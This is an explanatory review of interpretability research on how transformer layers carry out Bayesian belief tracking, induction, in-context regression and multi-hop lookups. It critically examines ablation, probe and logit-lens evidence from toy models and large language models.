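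In deeper models, later attention layers can read states that already summarise earlier symbols, so they are not restricted to separate corrections. The published version of Piotrowski and colleagues' paper extends the work to these models and reports that later layers refine the first layer's result. Agarwal and colleagues also studied deeper models on hidden Markov tasks.

### How do belief representations improve with training?

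In *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, Farrugia-Roberts (2026) tracked belief representations throughout training in 16 four-layer models. Each model had about 142,000 parameters and trained for 10 million steps on Mess3 with $\alpha = 0.85$ and $x = 0.05$. At regular intervals, Farrugia-Roberts measured how far the prediction loss exceeded the Bayesian minimum and the error of a linear probe trained to recover the correct beliefs from the last layer. Both errors fell smoothly and roughly followed a power law, so each time the number of training steps doubled, each error shrank by a roughly constant proportion.

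In one model trained for 100 million steps, the probe error eventually began to rise again and then started to level off. This may be because a finite Transformer can't represent the exact beliefs, so training passes close to the exact representation on its way to a slightly different one. For example, if a number moves steadily from 0 towards 1 and the ideal value is 0.95, its distance from the ideal falls to zero, then rises to 0.05 and stays there. This explanation rests on a single long run, and a simple version of it did not quantitatively match the measured curve.

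The two errors fall together, but this doesn't show that better belief representations cause better predictions. The results of Emneby and colleagues further complicate the comparison, because probe error can fall when a probe finds directions that the output ignores. Repeating their steering test at several points in training would show whether the part of the representation the model uses improves at the same rate.

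Training also affects how a model organises its beliefs when the data have several hidden causes. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) ran five three-state processes in parallel, three of them versions of Mess3, and combined their outputs into a single token from a vocabulary of 432. A single belief over all combinations of hidden states needs $3^5 - 1 = 242$ dimensions. If the processes are independent, five separate beliefs contain the same information in 10 dimensions, two per process.

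A four-layer model with a residual stream of width 120 learned the compact form. It took about 100 dimensions to explain 95 per cent of the variance in its states at the start of training, and 11 at the end. The error of linear probes for the five beliefs fell steadily with the prediction loss. Part of the separation was already present in the embedding, where the model had learned to split each token into the five outputs combined in it.

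The researchers then replaced some tokens with random ones. An observer can't tell which tokens are genuine, so beliefs about the five processes become linked, and keeping them separate loses information. The models still settled into about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps. They stayed close to that form when there was little noise, but with more noise they gradually added dimensions that improved their predictions. Early in training, the exact joint belief can therefore be the wrong target for a probe, even though it is the right basis for optimal prediction.

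## Is every layer needed when the exact Bayesian answer is known?

In deeper models, several layers can each do part of the inference. Agarwal and colleagues concluded from two Bayesian wind tunnels that each layer they studied makes a separate contribution to a Bayesian calculation.

### Two tasks with exact answers

The first task is the one that draws a new one-to-one mapping of 20 symbols for every sequence. The model sees pairs of inputs and outputs, then a new input whose output it has to predict. No input appears twice, so the earlier pairs show only which outputs are already taken. After $k-1$ pairs, the remaining outputs are equally likely, and the entropy of the correct prediction is

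$$H(k) = \log_2(20-k+1)$$

| Pairs seen | Outputs left | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 4.32 |
| 1 | 19 | 4.25 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.32 |
| 17 | 3 | 1.58 |
| 18 | 2 | 1.00 |

Agarwal and colleagues write that the entropy falls by one bit with each pair, but the first pair removes only 0.07 bits and the last removes 0.58. Dalal and colleagues give the correct step sizes in their follow-up.

The model has six layers, a residual stream of width 192 and 2.67 million parameters. On 2,000 new mappings, the entropy of its predictions differed from the correct value by an average of 0.003 bits.

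The second task uses hidden Markov models with five states and five symbols. Each sequence starts with a header that encodes its own transition and symbol probabilities, followed by 20 symbols. After each symbol, the transformer must give the probability of every hidden state (the belief state) rather than predict the next symbol. A nine-layer transformer came within 0.000075 bits of the correct entropy on average.

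Some of the published details conflict. The paper reports 2.68 million parameters for the nine-layer model, but nine layers of the stated width, 256, would have about 7 million. In the paper's comparison of architectures, the Transformer's error on hidden Markov tracking is 0.049 bits, about 650 times the headline figure. That error is still well below the 0.40 bits of a network with no attention, so the model clearly learned to track the states, but its exact accuracy is uncertain.

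### How much damage does removing a layer do?

Removing any one layer, including both its attention and its MLP, from the bijection model raised the entropy error more than tenfold. One attention head in layer 1 (layer 0 in the paper) mattered far more than any other single head, while many later heads were partly redundant. The layer 1 keys for different input symbols were nearly at right angles to each other, so a query could select one symbol without selecting others. Attention became more selective in deeper layers. From these results, Agarwal and colleagues infer that layer 1 sets up a separate direction for each hypothesis, the middle layers rule hypotheses out, and the last layers make the probabilities more precise.

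A tenfold increase would raise an error of 0.003 bits to only 0.03 bits, whereas a model that ignored all the pairs and gave every symbol a probability of 0.05 would be off by 1.11 bits on average. A model could therefore lose a layer, have ten times the error and still do most of the inference.

The task doesn't require six steps. A single attention head could recognise all the earlier outputs by their positions, average over them, and write a vector that lowers their logits. The other layers would only need to make the difference in logits large enough.

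Suppose a model works this way. Let $G$ be the gap between the logit of an available output and that of a used one. With $G = 9$ at every position, the average entropy error is 0.0031 bits, close to that of the trained model. Layer 1 creates a gap of 1.59, and each of the five later layers multiplies it by $\sqrt{2}$:

$$1.59 \times (\sqrt{2})^5 \approx 9$$

Removing any one of the later layers leaves a gap of 6.4 and an error of about 0.03 bits, ten times the error with all six layers. Removing layer 1 leaves no gap for the later layers to multiply, and the error is 1.11 bits. The example therefore reproduces both ablation results, that every layer matters and that layer 1 matters most. Yet only layer 1 uses the evidence, and the other five repeat the same operation.

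The trained model may well work differently from this example, but the ablations can't rule the example out. Agarwal and colleagues call the layers' contributions "non-interchangeable". Swapping two layers could test that claim, since swapping any two later layers in the example would change nothing.

As with other ablations, some of the damage may come from the unfamiliar states that later layers receive. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found such states across a wide range of intervention methods and showed that they can be harmless or misleading. Agarwal and colleagues do not state which replacement value they used.

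*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (Kousar and Zia, 2026) compares mean ablation with a control that applies the same disturbance with its entries shuffled. The two did almost equal damage in the vision model MambaVision. In DeiT-Small, a vision Transformer, mean ablation lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 percentage points more than the shuffled version. Running the same control on the bijection model would show how much of the tenfold rise comes from losing what the layer computed.

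### Is matching entropy enough?

Agarwal and colleagues state that a model performs correct Bayesian inference "if and only if" its entropy matches the correct entropy at every position. The "if" is false, because entropy doesn't depend on which outputs receive the probability. In the bijection task, the correct entropy depends only on the position. A model that counted the pairs and spread its probability evenly over any $20-k+1$ symbols would have no entropy error, even if some of those symbols were already paired with earlier inputs.

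The intact model is unlikely to do this, because training with cross-entropy heavily penalises giving the correct output a low probability. But training never constrains the ablated model. Its entropy error may therefore understate the damage if it favours the wrong outputs, or exaggerate the damage if only its confidence has changed. In the example with the growing gap, removing a later layer still leaves every available output ranked above every used one. The KL divergence from the correct distribution would detect the first problem, and the ranking of the outputs would reveal the second.

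The link between entropy and position also weakens some of the evidence about internal states. During the last third of training, the attention outputs in the bijection model spread out along a smooth curve ordered by entropy. Agarwal and colleagues interpret this as an increasingly precise representation of uncertainty. But if inputs never repeat, the same curve is ordered by position. The position vectors in $h_0$ might therefore let a linear probe recover the entropy perfectly before layer 1 runs.

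They also compared attention with MLPs by fitting a linear probe for entropy to the state before each sublayer, applying the same probe to the state after it, and measuring the change in error. They report that MLPs reduced the error most, and conclude that MLPs perform most of the numerical update while attention mainly routes information. However, in the chart's caption they first define a negative change as an improvement, then write that positive values mean a lower error. The main text doesn't settle which is right.

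Even with the sign settled, a sublayer could move the information about entropy to a new direction, which would make the old probe less accurate even though no information was lost. The probe results are therefore weak evidence that attention does little of the calculation.

Entropy is a stricter test in the hidden Markov task because there it depends on the symbols as well as the position. It still doesn't show whether the model assigns the probabilities to the right states. Agarwal and colleagues found that renumbering the hidden states barely changed the entropy error, but a model that consistently mixed up two states could pass the renumbering test too.

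Comparing full predictions solves that problem but may not identify the belief behind them. For example, a model that treats a coin as certainly fair and one that treats every possible bias as equally likely both give heads a probability of 0.5 on the first toss. After one head, the first model still gives 0.5, while the second gives 0.67. Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, use such differences to recover a model's belief. They have the model continue a sequence many times and calculate the share of 1s in each completed sequence. For a prompt with 5 ones and 27 zeros, the distribution of these shares closely matched the correct posterior for the probability of a 1.

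### What does attention in the last layers add?

Agarwal and colleagues also trained a version of the nine-layer model with no attention in its top two layers. The other layers could adapt during training, which avoids the main problem with ablating a finished model. The table gives the average entropy error in bits. Both models were trained only on sequences with 20 symbols.

| Symbols in the test | Full model | No attention in layers 8 and 9 |
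|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.000075 | 0.0016 |
| 30 | 0.0125 | 0.56 |
| 50 | 0.029 | 1.79 |

Attention in the last two layers is therefore unnecessary for a close fit at the training length. It is less clear whether this attention is "essential" for longer sequences, as the paper concludes. The highest possible entropy with five states is 2.32 bits, so an error of 1.79 is close to the worst possible, and it is more than four times the error of the network with no attention. The model's calculation has broken down on long sequences rather than just become less precise.

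One possible cause is the position vectors. Both models learn a separate vector for each position, and training on 20 symbols does not adjust the vectors for later positions. The version without late attention may handle these untrained vectors less well. It also has seven attention sublayers instead of nine, so the result could depend on how many there are rather than where they are. Removing attention from two lower layers instead would help show which matters.

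The full model's layers can't correspond one to one with Bayesian updates, since nine layers handle 20 updates very accurately and 50 fairly accurately. The model must process several symbols at once. For example, it could combine the updates in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on, which would take five rounds for 20 symbols and six for 50. Entropy errors alone don't show whether the model does this or uses an approximation that gives old evidence less weight.

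### Five beliefs from three values

Experiments with much smaller models show that a correct output doesn't require a correct belief after any particular layer. Mohammadpour and Franke (2026), in *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, trained 45 Transformers with two layers, one head per layer and 4,051 parameters each. The data consist of groups of three symbols in random order. One symbol stands for a hidden cause, or "parent", which is plus or minus with equal probability. The other two stand for its "children", and each child matches the parent with probability $p$. The symbols come in three sets, called contexts, with $p$ equal to 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9.

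If the parent has not appeared yet, each child is a piece of evidence about it. In log-odds, one child is worth $\lambda = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$ in the direction of its own sign, and the evidence from two children adds up. The correct belief therefore has five possible values. With $p = 0.8$, they are:

| Children seen | Correct probability of a plus parent | Correct log-odds | Signal after attention |
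|---|---|---|---|
| Two minus | 0.06 | $-2\lambda$ | −1 |
| One minus | 0.20 | $-\lambda$ | −1 |
| One of each | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| One plus | 0.80 | $\lambda$ | +1 |
| Two plus | 0.94 | $2\lambda$ | +1 |

The signal after attention has only three values because attention approximately averages the two symbols. Two plus children give the same signal as one plus child, and a plus and a minus cancel. In the one-layer Mess3 models, by contrast, attention added up the evidence.

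Most of the missing distinction comes from the final normalisation. Besides its sign, each symbol carries a vector marking it as the parent, the first child or the second child. These three vectors sum to zero, so the average of the two child vectors is half as long as the parent vector. The whole state is therefore shorter after two children, so the normalisation divides by a smaller number and makes the signal larger.

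For example, suppose the signal has length 1 and the vector that identifies the variable has length 3, at right angles to the signal. After one child, the state has length $\sqrt{1+9} = 3.16$ and the normalised signal is 0.32. After two children that agree, the identifying vector has length 1.5, the state has length 1.80 and the normalised signal is 0.55. The normalised signal has grown by a factor of 1.75, so the remaining components only have to supply the rest of the doubling.

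Mohammadpour and Franke also tested whether the models use this signal. They shifted it by different amounts just after attention and recorded the predictions for the parent and the other child. Bayes' rule links these two predictions. With $p = 0.8$, raising the probability that the parent is plus from 0.5 to 0.8 should raise the probability that the other child is plus from 0.5 to 0.68. The models' predictions moved together approximately as the rule requires, so the predictions depend on the signal.

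The models also applied the method in one context where their training never included predicting the parent after both children. Their answers were roughly right, although the log-odds for two agreeing children fell short of $2\lambda$. The state shrank only 67 per cent as much there as in the other contexts, so the normalisation amplified the signal too little.

In each model, only one of the two attention sublayers contributed usefully to the prediction. This was layer 1's in 31 models and layer 2's in the other 14. Patching that sublayer's output from one input into another carried over much of the difference in logits, while patching the other sublayer's output carried over almost none. In the 14 models that relied on layer 2's attention, neither sublayer of layer 1 contributed much to the increase in log-odds from a second child.

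Bayesian inference therefore doesn't always need every layer, and the layer that performs it can vary between models trained on the same task. Scoring each layer's write would also miss the contribution of the final normalisation, which isn't part of any layer. This task is simpler than hidden Markov tracking because it involves at most two pieces of indirect evidence. But the bijection task also needs only one attention step in principle, so all six layers may matter there because of how that model happened to learn rather than because the inference requires them.

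### When does more depth fail to help?

In Dalal and colleagues' harder tasks, where the type of mapping is also unknown, the six-layer model succeeded when it could recognise the type by matching symbols. In an involution, the symbols form pairs that map to each other, so if 3 maps to 9, then 9 maps to 3. Suppose a mapping of 16 symbols is equally likely to be a random involution or a random one-to-one mapping. Two examples with four different symbols raise the probability of an involution only to 0.55, but a third example that reverses one of them raises it to 0.95.

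The model's average entropy error on this task was 0.011 bits with numbers as tokens and 0.009 bits with symbols whose meanings changed in every sequence. The model could also tell involutions from mappings made of three-symbol cycles. Dalal and colleagues suggest that one attention head could do the matching by finding the earlier pair and copying its input, but they did not look for such a head.

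The rotation task with changing symbols, which the same kind of model failed, requires arithmetic instead. A model that only ruled out outputs already used would have an average error of about 1.27 bits. The failed model's error was 1.28 bits, which suggests that it learned only elimination. Increasing the size from 2.8 million to 316 million parameters lowered the error only to 1.17 bits.

The problem seems to be connecting two steps. A model trained only to translate symbols into numbers using the header reached 100 per cent accuracy. One trained to translate a symbol and then add a constant reached 18.6 per cent, compared with 6.25 per cent for guessing. Having enough layers for both steps therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will learn to connect them.

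Even with ordinary numbers, some types of mapping were too difficult for the model. Its error was 0.03 bits for multiplication by a constant modulo 17, but 1.11 bits for mappings of the form $ax+b$. An eight-layer model with 25 million parameters did no better, at 1.12 bits. This may be a limit of the training method rather than of Transformers. The original rotation model made no progress on recognising rotations for about 80,000 steps, then suddenly succeeded. Dalal and colleagues did not try the same training aids on the harder mappings.

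They leave layer ablations and probes of these models to future work. Nobody has yet shown whether the successful models identify the type of mapping in one layer and predict the output in another, or do both together.

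## Do successive layers carry out successive steps of an algorithm?

The steps of an algorithm can appear differently in the prediction trajectory depending on the task, as two tasks with known algorithms show. When a model continues a repeated sequence, its first layer can prepare the answer without any of it appearing in the trajectory. When a model fits a line to examples in its prompt, the trajectory can show a guess that improves at every layer.

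### Preparing an answer without showing it

In the two-layer models of Elhage and colleagues, continuing a repeated sequence takes two attention heads. The first, in layer 1, attends to the previous token and writes that token's identity into the residual stream. The second, the induction head in layer 2, computes its keys from this output, so each position's key describes the token before it. Its query describes the current token, so the best match is the position just after that token's earlier occurrence. The induction head then copies the token at that position.

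Take the sequence C, A, B, D, A, where the right prediction is B. Suppose the stream has separate dimensions for the current token, the previous token and the prediction, and the unembedding uses only the prediction dimensions. In layer 2, the attention score is 5 when the query and key match and 0 otherwise.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current token | C | A | B | D | A |
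| Previous token, written by layer 1 | none | C | A | B | D |
| Layer 2 attention from position 5 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.974 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

If the layer 2 head adds six times its weighted average of the tokens to the logits, B gets a probability of 0.99. Before layer 2, the readout gives each of the four symbols 0.25, so layer 1 contributes nothing directly to the prediction. But without layer 1, all the keys are empty, so layer 2 attends equally to every position. A occurs twice, so it gets a probability of 0.53 and B gets 0.16.

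A better lens would not have found B any earlier, because after layer 1 the stream at position 5 contains A and D, and nothing there depends on the B at position 3. A probe at position 3 could recover the pair "A, then B", so layer 1's work is easy to find there, but not at position 5, where the model makes the prediction.

Elhage and colleagues also ran an ablation that separates a head's influence on later attention from the other effects of its output. They saved the attention weights from an ordinary run and held them fixed while removing head outputs. With the weights fixed, the layer 2 heads mattered much more than the layer 1 heads. In the example, layer 1 would not matter under this ablation, because it only directs layer 2's attention.

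Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved that one layer can do this task only if it is exponentially larger than a two-layer model that can do it. Size here is the number of heads times the width times the bits of precision. Maitra, Sood and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Space Attention*, avoided this limit by changing attention. They added to each key a multiple of its difference from the previous position's key, and a single layer then reached an accuracy of 0.949. Making the same change only to the queries left the model below chance. This fits the account above, in which the key at B's position has to carry information about A. The benefit depends on the task, since ordinary attention did best on another version of induction in small models.

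Models with more layers than they need may do induction in other ways. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) tracked three induction circuits that compete during training in a three-layer model with one head per layer.

### Improving a visible guess

In-context linear regression gives a model pairs of numbers that follow $y = wx$, then a new input $x_q$. The slope $w$ changes with every prompt, so the model has to work it out from the $N$ examples. One way is gradient descent on the squared error:

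$$\mathcal{L}(w) = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} (w x_j - y_j)^2$$

Starting from $w = 0$, one step with learning rate $\eta$ gives the slope $w_1$ and a prediction for the new input:

$$w_1 = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_j y_j x_j, \qquad w_1 x_q = \sum_j \frac{\eta\, y_j}{N}\,(x_j x_q)$$

von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, pointed out that the second sum has the form of an attention head without the softmax. The query is $x_q$, the keys are the $x_j$, and the values are the $y_j$ times a constant.

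For a second step, the layer must also update the examples. Suppose each position stores a pair $(x_j, y_j)$, the last position stores $(x_q, 0)$, and the values are $-\eta y_j/N$. The layer then subtracts $w_1 x_j$ from every $y_j$, which leaves the part of $y_j$ that the current slope does not explain. An identical second layer can fit these remainders. The last position collects the prediction with a minus sign, which the readout reverses. (Only the examples supply keys and values.)

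With the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), a new input of 3 and a learning rate of 0.2, the correct answer is 6:

| After layer | Remainders | Slope so far | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2, 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1, 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.5, 1 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 0.25, 0.5 | 1.75 | 5.25 |

Each layer halves the error. The layers' direct contributions are 3, 1.5 and 0.75, but their total effects are equal. Without layer 1, layer 2 receives the original examples and takes the first step instead, so the model ends at 4.5. Removing layer 2 or layer 3 also gives 4.5. Layer 1 is therefore no more important than the others here, even though its direct contribution is the largest. In the induction circuit, layer 1 contributes nothing directly, but the circuit doesn't work without it.

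Training a model with one linear attention layer does produce this solution. In experiments by von Oswald and colleagues with ten examples and ten-dimensional inputs, the trained layer's predictions almost exactly matched those of one gradient step, even on inputs outside the training range. After rescaling, the layer's weights also matched the construction. When they applied the trained layer repeatedly with a damping factor, the error fell just as it does in repeated gradient descent. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that a single layer of this kind can do no better than one gradient step.

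However, the number of layers need not equal the number of steps. When von Oswald and colleagues put each $x$ and its $y$ in separate tokens, a two-layer model matched one gradient step instead of two. Shortly before the model's performance improved in training, layer 1 became sensitive to the neighbouring token, which suggests that it copies each pair into one position. Layer 1 therefore prepares the data, much like the previous-token head, and layer 2 performs the single gradient step.

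### Gradient descent or Newton's method?

Deeper models beat plain gradient descent with one step per layer. One candidate for what they do instead is an iterative form of Newton's method. In one dimension, the best slope is $\sum_j x_j y_j$ divided by $S = \sum_j x_j^2$. The method approximates $1/S$ without dividing, by repeating

$$M_{k+1} = 2M_k - M_k S M_k$$

In the example, $S = 5$ and $\sum_j x_j y_j = 10$. Starting from $M_0 = 0.1$, the estimates approach 0.2, with values of 0.1, 0.15, 0.1875 and 0.1992. The predictions are 3, 4.5, 5.63 and 5.98. Gradient descent takes 1, 2, 4 and 8 steps to reach the same values, because each Newton iteration squares the relative error while each gradient step halves it. If a model's layers performed Newton iterations, the number of gradient steps needed to match them would grow exponentially with depth.

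Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, found this pattern in a 12-layer model with softmax attention. Each prompt had up to 40 examples with 20-dimensional inputs. They trained a new readout for every layer, then found how many iterations of Newton's method or gradient descent produced errors most similar to that layer's. From layer 3 to layer 9, each layer advanced by about three Newton iterations. Some single layers made as much progress as hundreds of gradient descent steps.

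They also tested inputs whose variance was 100 times larger in some directions than in others, which slows gradient descent badly. Gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps, while the Transformer matched 21 Newton iterations, the same number as on evenly spread inputs.

A readout fitted to each layer can do computation that the model has not yet done at that layer, so some of the improvement could come from the readouts. But predictions from an LSTM, an older type of network without attention, did not improve from layer to layer, so the readouts are unlikely to be the main explanation.

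The evidence against plain gradient descent in this model is strong, but the evidence for Newton's method in particular is weaker. Another algorithm that uses curvature, BFGS, also fitted well, so Fu and colleagues claim only that the model approximates some second-order method. They proved that a Transformer can perform $k$ Newton iterations with $k + 8$ layers, but this construction would give a 12-layer model only 4 iterations, far fewer than the 21 that the trained model matched. *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* (Giannou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives a construction that uses two linear-attention layers for each iteration of matrix inversion. The trained model must be more efficient than either construction.

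The two sides are also closer than the names of the methods suggest. von Oswald and colleagues had already found that their deeper models fitted a variant they call GD++, in which each layer also transforms the inputs:

$$x_j \leftarrow (I - \gamma XX^\top)\,x_j$$

Here $X$ contains all the example inputs and $\gamma$ is a constant. The transformation evens out the data. If the squared inputs add up to 4 in one direction and 1 in another, a $\gamma$ of 0.1 changes these totals to 1.44 and 0.81, so one learning rate suits both directions much better. The benefit compounds because each layer receives inputs that earlier layers have already evened out. Fu and colleagues acknowledge later work showing that a variant of gradient descent can imitate Newton's method in this way. Predictions alone may not distinguish the two methods.

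A model whose error matches an algorithm's may be using a different method. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) trained a small model whose error was comparable to that of four gradient steps, but the known construction needs three layers for just two steps, and the model seems too simple to carry out four. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) offers an alternative without successive steps. Layer normalisation divides by a quantity that depends on the data, so it can supply the division in the least-squares formula. Trained models matched this construction only partly, and the model from one training run may not have used normalisation this way.

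Interventions such as skipping a layer would be more informative. If each middle layer of Fu and colleagues' model advances the calculation by three iterations, skipping one should leave the output about three iterations behind. A model whose layers have specialised roles would probably do much worse with a layer skipped.

### How many layers do several lookups need?

Induction takes one lookup, and the $k$-hop version of the task chains several. In the sequence b a e b c a b e b d e a, the last token is "a". The previous "a" is followed by "b", which is the one-hop answer. The nearest "b" before that one is followed by "c", which is the two-hop answer.

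Eight hops might seem to need at least eight layers, but in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024), the number of layers that suffices is only

$$L = \lfloor \log_2 k \rfloor + 2$$

The model can use fewer layers than hops by doubling the number of hops at each layer. After layer 2, every position can store where one hop from it leads. In layer 3, each position looks up its destination and copies the destination stored there, so it now stores where two hops lead. Layer 4 extends this to four hops and layer 5 to eight. A probe at the last position might therefore find the results of hops 1, 2, 4 and 8, but it would not find hop 3 between hops 2 and 4.

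Trained models follow the formula closely. Sanford and colleagues trained models with two to six layers on sequences of 100 tokens. The models with four, five and six layers learned up to about 4, 8 and 16 hops respectively, and their attention patterns corresponded to intermediate destinations. *Positional Attention* (2024) also found that three layers were enough for three hops, as the formula predicts. Adding heads to a single layer is a poor substitute for adding layers. *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026) proves that a one-layer attention-only model with $k$ heads cannot do $k+1$ hops.

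The requirement seems to differ when the facts are in the model's weights instead of its prompt. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained models on invented facts such as "Jennifer's instructor is Robert" and on questions such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" The table shows the percentage of new questions that models of different depths answered correctly.

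| Hops | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers | 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31 | 96 | 97 | 100 |
| 3 | 13 | 55 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 25 | 38 | 83 | 95 |

The model needed one more layer than the number of hops to exceed 90 per cent accuracy. Doubling is harder here than in the $k$-hop task, where a position stores just one destination. To combine two relations before knowing the person, the model would need a table of answers for everyone.

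Yao and colleagues traced each lookup in a 12-layer model trained on four-hop questions by patching in states from questions that differed in only one person along the chain. Changing the first person had its strongest effect at layer 1, changing the second mattered mainly at layers 2 and 3, and changing later people mattered at deeper layers. Using probes, they could identify all of these people from the states at the last position of the prompt.

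They also proved that the number of layers must grow with the number of hops for some sets of relations, provided that attention does not depend on the person in the question:

$$L \ge \frac{k}{8pdH}$$

Here $p$ is the number of bits per value, $d$ the width and $H$ the number of heads. Their model has a width of 768 and 12 heads, so with 16-bit values the denominator is about 1.2 million, and the bound doesn't explain why four hops took five layers. The table may reflect what a Transformer learns in training more than what it can represent.

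Learning the steps also takes a lot of training data. On the larger of two datasets, learning four hops took 100 times as many training questions as learning two. Starting with easier questions reduced this to 5 times as many.

### When does training find a shortcut?

Some chains of lookups have a shortcut. If people sit in a circle and every relation means a certain number of seats to the left, a model can add up the numbers and do a single lookup, however long the chain is. *Shortcut Solutions Learned by Transformers Impair Continual Compositional Reasoning* (2026) cites earlier work in which shallow Transformers learned shortcuts for problems that seem to require sequential steps.

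Another shortcut is to ignore the start of the chain. If each relation links 50 people to random members of another group of 50, the 50 starting people lead to only about 16 different people after four relations, on average. A model can then do better than chance without knowing whom the question is about. This may be why the two-layer model of Yao and colleagues got 25 per cent on four-hop questions, where guessing gives 2 per cent. For its long chains, *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) used relations that are permutations, so different starting points always lead to different answers.

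Kohli and colleagues also used the logit lens to watch a model switch from memorising answers to composing facts. The model was trained on two-hop questions and applied the same four layers twice. Early in training, it answered training questions correctly, but the lens did not reliably show the intermediate entity. Later, the lens showed the intermediate entity first and the answer at a greater depth. Finally, the model could also combine facts it had never combined during training.

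An ordinary eight-layer model never reached this last stage. For unfamiliar combinations, the lens could show the correct intermediate entity, but the second lookup failed. Kohli and colleagues attribute this to the second fact being available only in the earlier layers, because training had never required the deeper layers to store it. So even when the lens shows a correct intermediate result, the next layers may not be able to use it.

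### Does a late jump mean late computation?

A trajectory tends to be smooth when partial computation improves the prediction, as when a model makes half the correction to a slope. In a chain of lookups through permutations, knowing an intermediate entity does not improve the prediction until the model also applies the remaining relations, so the prediction can stay at chance until the last lookup and then jump. In the eight-hop task, the jump would come at layer 5, even though that layer only combines two four-hop results that earlier layers prepared.

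The choice of measure can also make steady progress look like a jump. If the regression example had a fourth layer, its prediction would be 5.63. If the readout reported only the nearest whole number, the correct answer, 6, would first appear after layer 4, even though that layer changes the prediction the least. Measuring the error instead of the top answer would show the gradual improvement.

Averaging can hide jumps in the same way. Suppose a five-layer model answers equal numbers of one-, two-, four- and eight-hop questions by doubling, and each answer appears as soon as the model finds it. Each trajectory jumps once, after layer 2, 3, 4 or 5, but the average accuracy rises by the same amount at each of these layers, which looks like gradual refinement.

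A late jump is therefore good evidence that the answer becomes readable late, but not that the earlier layers did little. The sudden rise that Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal found on multiple-choice questions could reflect a new answer, a new encoding of an existing one, or one option narrowly overtaking another. A probability or margin for each question would help to identify narrow overtaking. Any search for intermediate results before the jump should also cover other positions, because the induction circuit stores them there.

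## Which toy-model findings hold in large language models?

Researchers don't know in advance which intermediate results a large language model computes, so they skip, swap, patch and read out its layers, and compare the effects at different depths. Most studies find that early layers build representations that later layers depend on, while layers in the second half mainly adjust the current prediction. The studies disagree about whether models use more layers for harder problems.

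### What do the layers of a large model do?

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark tested four GPT-2 and four Pythia models on a million tokens of text. They skipped one layer at a time or swapped two neighbouring layers. For most layers, the altered models kept 72 to 95 per cent of the original accuracy. Skipping or moving the first layer ruined every model's predictions, and swapping the last two layers did the same to the Pythia models but not to the GPT-2 models. Swapping two middle layers did less damage than skipping one, so these layers don't depend heavily on their exact order.

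From these and other experiments, they propose that the models work in four stages:

| Stage | Proposed work | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenisation | Combine neighbouring tokens into words and names | Early attention goes mostly to the last few tokens |
| Feature engineering | Build features of the text | Probes improve, but the logit lens shows little progress |
| Prediction ensembling | Turn features into candidate tokens | MLP units that promote particular tokens become common, peaking at about 85% of the depth |
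| Residual sharpening | Remove unsuitable candidates and adjust confidence | Units that suppress tokens outnumber those that promote them |

Lad and colleagues call this evidence tentative and say that the stages overlap. To test the third stage, they trained probes on promoting and suppressing units to predict whether the next token would be "-ing". Probes on groups of units did better than probes on any single unit, and sometimes better than the model. The researchers take this as a sign that the model combines the units' outputs like votes, but a probe with more inputs would usually do better anyway.

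Csordás and colleagues measured how much layers affect one another in Llama 3.1 70B, using ten school mathematics problems. They skipped one layer and calculated the relative change in the write of each later layer $l$:

$$\frac{\lVert g_l - \tilde g_l\rVert}{\lVert g_l\rVert}$$

The researchers kept the largest value over all positions and problems to avoid missing layers that matter only occasionally. Skipping a layer in the first half changed later writes far more than skipping one in the second half, but layers in both halves mattered about equally for the output at the current position. When they skipped a layer only at earlier positions, most layers in the second half had almost no effect on later positions. The late layers therefore seem to do important work on the current prediction without producing results that later positions reuse.

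Csordás and colleagues also tested whether extra layers perform new kinds of computation. They fitted linear maps from every layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has 28 layers, to every layer of Qwen2.5-14B, which has 48. The maps worked best between layers at the same relative depth, so they infer that the larger model spreads the same computation over more layers. The result shows that the two models form similar representations in a similar order, but even the best map for a layer could miss whatever is new in the larger model.

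*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) used the tuned lens to follow the prediction trajectories of four models. In Pythia 6.9B, the ten most common tokens made up more than 75 per cent of the top predictions after the first layer, but only about a third of the final ones. By the last layer, the model had replaced about 80 per cent of those early predictions. When the final prediction was a word such as "the" or "of", it first became the top prediction around layer 5, while nouns and verbs took until about layer 20.

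Gupta and colleagues describe the early predictions as statistical guesses that context later refines. But a tuned lens can return common tokens even if the state holds no usable information. The researchers also fitted a lens that learned from the most common token 1,000 times less often, and that token still dominated the early readouts. This makes it unlikely that the fitting biased the results, but it doesn't show that the early layers themselves promote common tokens.

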